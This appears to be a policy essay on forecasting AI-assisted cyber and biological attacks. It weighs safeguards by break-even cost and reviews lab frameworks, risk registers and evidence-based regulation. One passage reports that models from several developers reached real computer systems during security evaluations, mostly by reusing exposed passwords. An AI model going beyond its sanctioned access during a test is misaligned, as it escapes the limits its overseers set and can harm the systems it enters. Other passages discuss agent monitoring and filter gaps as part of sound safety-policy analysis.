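The NCSC forecast a rise in the volume of attacks, and the volume rose. Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* reported that the agency handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But that count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. The agency's 2024 assessment had suggested that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively.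 Attacks can rise for other reasons, so such a rise is weak evidence of effective AI use.

The "marked rise" of November 2026 refers to attacks that used AI, and the agency did not put a number on it. AI-assisted attacks can also rise without a rise in total attacks. If hackers launch 1,000 attacks a month and the share using AI goes from 10% to 40%, AI-assisted attacks quadruple while the total stays the same. This may be why officials reported no rise in exploitation in early November and a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later. Another possible reason is that reports from victims took several weeks to accumulate.

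Figures on how attackers get in are also suggestive. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, citing Verizon's annual study, reported that exploited software flaws were behind 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would matter most in finding and exploiting flaws. But the share could have risen because breaches through exploited flaws became more common or because other breaches became less common. For every 100 breaches in the earlier year, the same increase would result if those through exploited flaws rose from 20 to 36 while others stayed at 80, or if others fell from 80 to about 45 while those through exploited flaws stayed at 20.

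A cruder method predicted the number of entries in the ledger fairly well. Repeating the growth from 2024 to 2025 would have predicted about 237 entries for 2026, and the ledger was on pace for about 200. This shows only that the number of entries was predictable, and that number depends partly on press attention.

The NCSC did best at predicting how novel attacks would be. Attackers used familiar methods faster and more often, as both assessments had predicted. That general prediction was fairly safe, because most attackers in most years use familiar methods. The NCSC's more specific prediction, that criminals would adapt security-testing software and AI models for their own use, closely matched what the agency saw 18 months later.

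The agency was less accurate about who would benefit. In 2024 it expected sophisticated uses of AI to remain limited to attackers with money, expertise and data, although it saw a "realistic possibility" that these would matter less as better models spread. By late 2026 an attacker could search a victim's systems exhaustively with cheap models.

Halstead and Righetti studied one narrow scenario, so their worm forecast was not wrong about novelty. In the autumn attacks, however, agents found forgotten passwords and unprotected connections that might once have gone unnoticed for years, and they did not need elite exploits. Anyone who had used the worm model as a guide to AI hacking in general would have watched for the wrong ability.

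Both organisations' forecasts started from what hostile people would do with AI, so neither covered harm without an attacker, such as a model breaking into a system during a test. Over the summer of 2026, as Martin reported, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

The evidence is thinnest on damage. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the autumn attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network. A foothold may lead to a serious theft months later or to nothing. Without an estimate of total losses, nobody can say whether the damage rose along with the number of attacks.

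The autumn attacks that the NCSC described did not include a data-destroying worm. This hardly tests GovAI's estimate, which depended on an ability that had not been shown to be widely available. Even if it had been, one year without a major worm would be weak evidence. The chance of such a year is 87% at the base rate of 13%, and would be 61% if AI had tripled that rate. One such year therefore favours the base rate by only 1.4 to 1, and it would take more than eight in a row to favour it by 20 to 1.

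### Attacks that need physical work

Hacking was a favourable test for forecasters because attempts are so frequent that a change shows up quickly. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and AI raises their success rate from 5% to 15%, monthly successes rise from 50 to 150 and defenders notice within weeks. Righetti's figures for epidemic terrorism include a rate that implies one attempt every five years. At that rate, the same tripling would lower the chance of a decade without a success from about 90% to 74%, so most decades would have no successes with or without AI's help.

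The worms of 2017 are a poor guide to biological attacks for a related reason. Two attacks followed the leak within two months because attackers could already do everything else. Someone with an equally good shortcut for designing a virus would still face the laboratory work and other practical steps. Many people were also waiting to use the new hacking tools, often for profit. A quarter of the major worms were clearly released to make money, and an epidemic offers no comparable reward.

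Software defenders can also recover faster than defenders against biological threats. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of widely used programs install a security fix within two weeks to three months. Nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system that quickly, so a biological threat could last longer.

Some parts of a biological attack resemble hacking, since planning, designing a sequence and troubleshooting a protocol happen largely at a computer. The epidemic panel's date was too late and the worm panel's probably was too, whereas forecasters expected too much of chatbots in the laboratory trial. Two surveys and one trial are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to be more suspicious of late dates for computer-based steps than of late dates for physical ones.

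If biology followed the pattern of autumn 2026, the first sign of AI's help would be more attempts with old methods, such as ricin, and few or none with an engineered virus. Police and health agencies would see them first, if anyone did. The NCSC was able to report a rise in hacking about two months after it began because victims were already sending it incidents every week. The biological attacks in Oregon and Kameido took far longer to discover.

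## Deciding while the estimate stays wide

Police and health agencies may learn that AI helped with a biological attack only after the attack. Governments and companies therefore have to choose safeguards beforehand, while estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of ten or more. They can often decide despite this uncertainty, because the decision usually depends on whether the risk is above a certain level, and even a wide range of estimates can fall entirely above or below that level.

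### The break-even point

A safeguard is worth its cost if the expected loss it prevents is larger. If it costs C a year and removes a fraction f of the expected annual loss, it breaks even when that loss is C/f.

Righetti valued the harm that AI would add through lone-attacker epidemics at about $100 billion a year, counting each of 12,000 expected deaths at about $8.75 million. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve that harm. It breaks even if the harm is $2 billion a year, a fiftieth of his estimate. His range runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion, and even at the bottom the safeguard would prevent $5 billion of harm a year. His reviewers' medians were lower and imply 6,000 extra deaths a year, or about $53 billion. The medians of the six experts among them imply only 2,000, or about $18 billion. The safeguard is worth buying at all of these figures, so people whose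 estimates differ by a factor of 100 can still agree to buy it.

Their disagreement matters more when the safeguard is expensive. One that cost $20 billion a year and had the same effect would break even at $40 billion, which is above the experts' figure and below Righetti's.

Analysts can do the same calculation for the probability. At $8.75 million a life, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $22 trillion. The $1 billion safeguard is then worth its cost if AI adds more than about 1 in 11,000 to the yearly chance of such an epidemic. It may be easier to judge whether the added risk is above that threshold than to estimate the risk itself.

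The $100 billion figure is for AI that has passed both of Righetti's capability thresholds. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has passed them, the expected added harm is $10 billion, five times the break-even point. The safeguard would be worth buying if that chance is above 2%.

The weakest number is often the estimate of how much harm a safeguard prevents. If attackers switched to an equally capable model without filters, a filter on one company's model might prevent only 2% of the harm, and the break-even point would rise from $2 billion to $50 billion. Safeguards can also have gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters had not covered contractors' traffic for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

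### What the calculation leaves out

A break-even calculation adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. An AI company pays for its safeguards, but most victims of an epidemic would not be its customers. If the company counts only its own possible losses, such as lawsuits and lost sales, it will buy too little protection. A government that orders a safeguard can make the opposite mistake, because the burden of having harmless requests refused falls on the model's users.

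Releasing a model is also harder to undo than delaying it, because a company can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Suppose a release would bring $5 billion in benefits if the model is safe and $30 billion in losses if it is dangerous, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now gains $1.5 billion on average. Suppose a three-month delay would cost $1 billion of the benefits but reveal whether the model is dangerous. Waiting then gains $3.6 billion on average, because the company would release the model only if it were safe.

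False alarms do harm too. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company had launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic considered this better than delaying the release by weeks or months to perfect the filter. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%. The filter still caught questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

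Suppose such a filter wrongly interrupts two million requests a day, and each interruption wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time. The wasted time would add $730 million a year to the cost of a $1 billion safeguard. Cutting the interruptions by 85% would reduce that addition to about $110 million. Neither figure includes the value of medicines that researchers would have found sooner with the better model.

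The calculation can also justify almost anything if somebody makes up the probability. Someone who asserts a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack that kills all eight billion people gets 8,000 expected deaths a year, a loss valued at about $70 billion. Righetti's estimate deserves more weight because other people can check some of its steps. He wrote that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and compared the right response to making seat belts compulsory instead of banning cars. He also thought that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year should compete for money with other public health needs, such as preventing natural pandemics.

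### Lines that institutions have drawn

Some institutions decide in advance how much danger is too much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

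Righetti judged that his scenario meets this definition, and gave its dollar threshold as $100 billion. OpenAI's wording is "hundreds of billions", so his $100 billion estimate falls short, but the thousands of deaths are enough to meet the definition. More importantly, OpenAI's definition describes a single event, whereas Righetti's $100 billion is an average over many years, nearly all of them without an epidemic. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be severe harm under the definition even if the chance of it happening were one in a billion.

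OpenAI's rules therefore depend on what a model can do, and include no numerical probability. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. Because the comparison is always with 2021, many small improvements can add up to a large one.

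The framework also covers dangers with no recorded incidents. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, people could not have caused it on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021. In a footnote, OpenAI accepts that safeguards may be needed against "harms that have never been realized". The 2021 condition comes close to requiring that a danger have no past cases, so nobody can use their absence as a reason to ignore it.

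The British government uses probabilities in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each risk gets a likelihood score from 1 to 5, based on the chance that a reasonable worst case happens at least once in the assessment period. The top score starts at 25% because everything on the list is fairly unlikely. The Record reported that one edition put a civil nuclear accident below 0.2% and a larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack at 1–5%. That edition also rated a nationwide power failure, which Great Britain has never had.

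Righetti plotted his estimates on a chart adapted from the register and found that AI would move lone-attacker epidemics into a more worrying category. That category is uncertain. His yearly chance of 0.15% without AI falls in the lowest band, and his 1.05% with AI is just inside the 1–5% band. The reviewers' median of 0.6% would be one band lower. Over a five-year assessment period, his 1.05% would become 5.1%, one band higher. His 90% interval, from 0.15% to about 13% a year, spans four of the five bands.

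A rule based on probabilities therefore has to specify which number in the range it applies to. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. If the limit were a 2% yearly chance, Righetti's median would be within it, but the top of his interval would exceed it. Using the top of the interval is more cautious, but it rewards developers who report narrow ranges.

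Touzet and colleagues also looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. A DNA supplier could adopt a fixed rule, such as never shipping smallpox sequences to an unverified customer, without estimating how many of its customers are terrorists. AI developers have more trouble offering such guarantees because nobody can fully explain how their models work.

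### "Could not rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required the stricter protections unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below a danger threshold. Anthropic had established this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but later said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

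The protections were filters for a narrow class of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's computing systems, so that a thief copying the large model would probably be noticed. Anthropic accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found them unnecessary. The decision fits the break-even calculation because the protections imposed a small burden compared with the possible harm and were easy to reverse.

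The same standard is harder to apply when the response is expensive, since people can rarely rule anything out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The framework calls for halting development of a model that does reach that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead tightened its security, monitored everything Astra did as an agent, and paused only the internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It released a version called GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

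Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". It kept its precautions, but found that its own uncertainty gave it only a weak case for other companies and governments to act.

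Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, keeps the 2025 protections as a minimum for models that could help people with basic training make known weapons. For future dangers, it replaces fixed lists of controls with a recommendation that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. This leaves the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendation if other developers do not. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

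The policy also requires Anthropic to explain publicly, every three to six months, why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If that explanation depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and a separate trust must approve it. The new version describes uncertainty more openly, but it makes it harder to hold the company accountable, because outsiders cannot tell in advance which test result would stop a release.

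### How much evidence should come first

Companies can choose their own precautions, but a government that imposes them on everyone needs a better justification. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued that demanding strong proof of harm before regulating favours inaction. Researchers find it easier to document harms that have happened before and are simple to measure, so they have less evidence about unprecedented attacks. Companies also control much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues compared some calls for more evidence about AI to those the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries made to delay regulation.

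That history is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it does not show that any particular warning about AI is correct. Governments can also act too early on bad evidence. A government that trusted the 80% ransomware figure in 2025 might have paid for AI defences while hospitals still lacked basic login checks.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared when the danger arrives and may no longer be able to reduce it. The dilemma is hardest when AI abilities improve in sudden jumps.

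Opponents of acting on speculation also worry that rules will target the wrong thing. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. The attacks of autumn 2026 give his first objection some support, because many of the attackers used cheap models. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that a government owes people a justification they could reasonably accept, is strongest against rules that stop people from building or using something.

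Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, proposed rules that would produce evidence as well as respond to it. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Casper and colleagues also want the first rules to help people find and study risks. The two groups therefore agree on much of what to do first, and California's SB 53, signed a year after the veto, mostly requires disclosure. The groups have not settled what governments should do about a danger that might arrive before there is evidence of it.

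The break-even calculation gives a partial answer by requiring more evidence for more expensive rules. If Righetti's $100 billion would follow once AI passed his thresholds, a $1 billion safeguard is worth buying at a 2% chance that AI has passed them. The $20 billion safeguard is worth buying at a 40% chance, and a reporting rule that costs a few million dollars is worthwhile even at a very small chance.

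### What would be worth finding out

A study helps a decision-maker only if one of its possible results would change the decision. Economists call the expected improvement in the decision's outcome the value of information. For the $1 billion safeguard, that value is almost zero, because the safeguard is worth its cost across Righetti's whole range.

For the $20 billion safeguard, suppose the added harm is equally likely to be $10 billion or $100 billion a year. Halving it would save $5 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second. A government that buys the safeguard without knowing which is true loses $15 billion or gains $30 billion, an average gain of $7.5 billion. If it could find out first, it would buy only in the second case and gain $15 billion on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to $7.5 billion a year. A real study would be worth less, because it would take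 time and its answer would be imperfect.

Anthropic's quick biology tests have lost most of their value by this standard, because its models already pass most of them and another pass would not change any decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company making a similar admission about an unreleased model, saying that its most concrete task-based tests could no longer detect the model's improvements. A laboratory trial could still change a decision, for example by showing that a company could safely relax its filters for students, but the result would soon be out of date.

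Other facts stay useful for longer. Righetti considers his evidence weakest on how many people would try to cause an epidemic and whether known viruses could start one. Government agencies could study the first question by counting cases in their closed files, and a new AI model would not make that count obsolete. If there were a tenth as many plotters as he assumed, his $100 billion estimate would fall to $10 billion, and the $20 billion safeguard would no longer be worth its cost. The second question is riskier to study, because a published answer would help attackers choose a virus. For that reason, Righetti left some details out of his analysis and offered to share them with certain decision-makers.

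A reporting rule can have the same kind of value. Suppose a government required DNA suppliers to report every order they blocked as dangerous. Fifty serious cases a year would give the government a reason to extend screening to suppliers that don't yet do it. If suppliers reported none, the government could test the screening with fake orders before deciding whether to spend the money elsewhere. Current AI incident laws would not produce this count, because they apply to companies that develop or use AI.

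### Acting without a number

A security team often lacks the time and data for any of this. It can start with measures that also stop common attacks, since the NCSC thought such measures would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. A hospital is better protected, whether or not the next attacker uses AI, if it installs urgent software fixes quickly, requires a second login check, closes forgotten accounts and keeps backups offline.

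A government can usually decide to buy many defences against epidemics without settling the argument about AI. Disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and the capacity to make vaccines quickly would help against a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a pandemic as catastrophic in impact, with a 5–25% likelihood. Suppose the chance of a natural pandemic is 10% and AI-assisted attackers add one percentage point. If these measures work equally well against both, the added threat raises their benefit by only a tenth.

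Filters on AI models and checks on DNA orders are different, since they are mainly useful against deliberate misuse. For measures like these, a team can agree in advance on the signals that would make it act. Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds suggests choosing signals that two people would record in the same way. "AI attacks are getting serious" fails that test. A hospital's list might look like this:

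| Signal | Step agreed in advance | When to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A national agency reports that attackers are exploiting new flaws within a day of publication | Install urgent fixes within 24 hours instead of two weeks | The agency reports that the typical gap is back above two weeks |
| Another hospital confirms a break-in by an AI agent | Search for exposed passwords and unused accounts within two days | After two monthly searches that find none |
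| Staff receive a cloned-voice call asking for money or access | Confirm all such requests by calling a known number | Never, because it costs almost nothing |

The list should name the person who decides whether a signal has occurred, because a busy team can easily put off an expensive step. It also needs a review date. If a year passes without any of the signals, the team should check that somebody was watching for them before it concludes that the danger is low.
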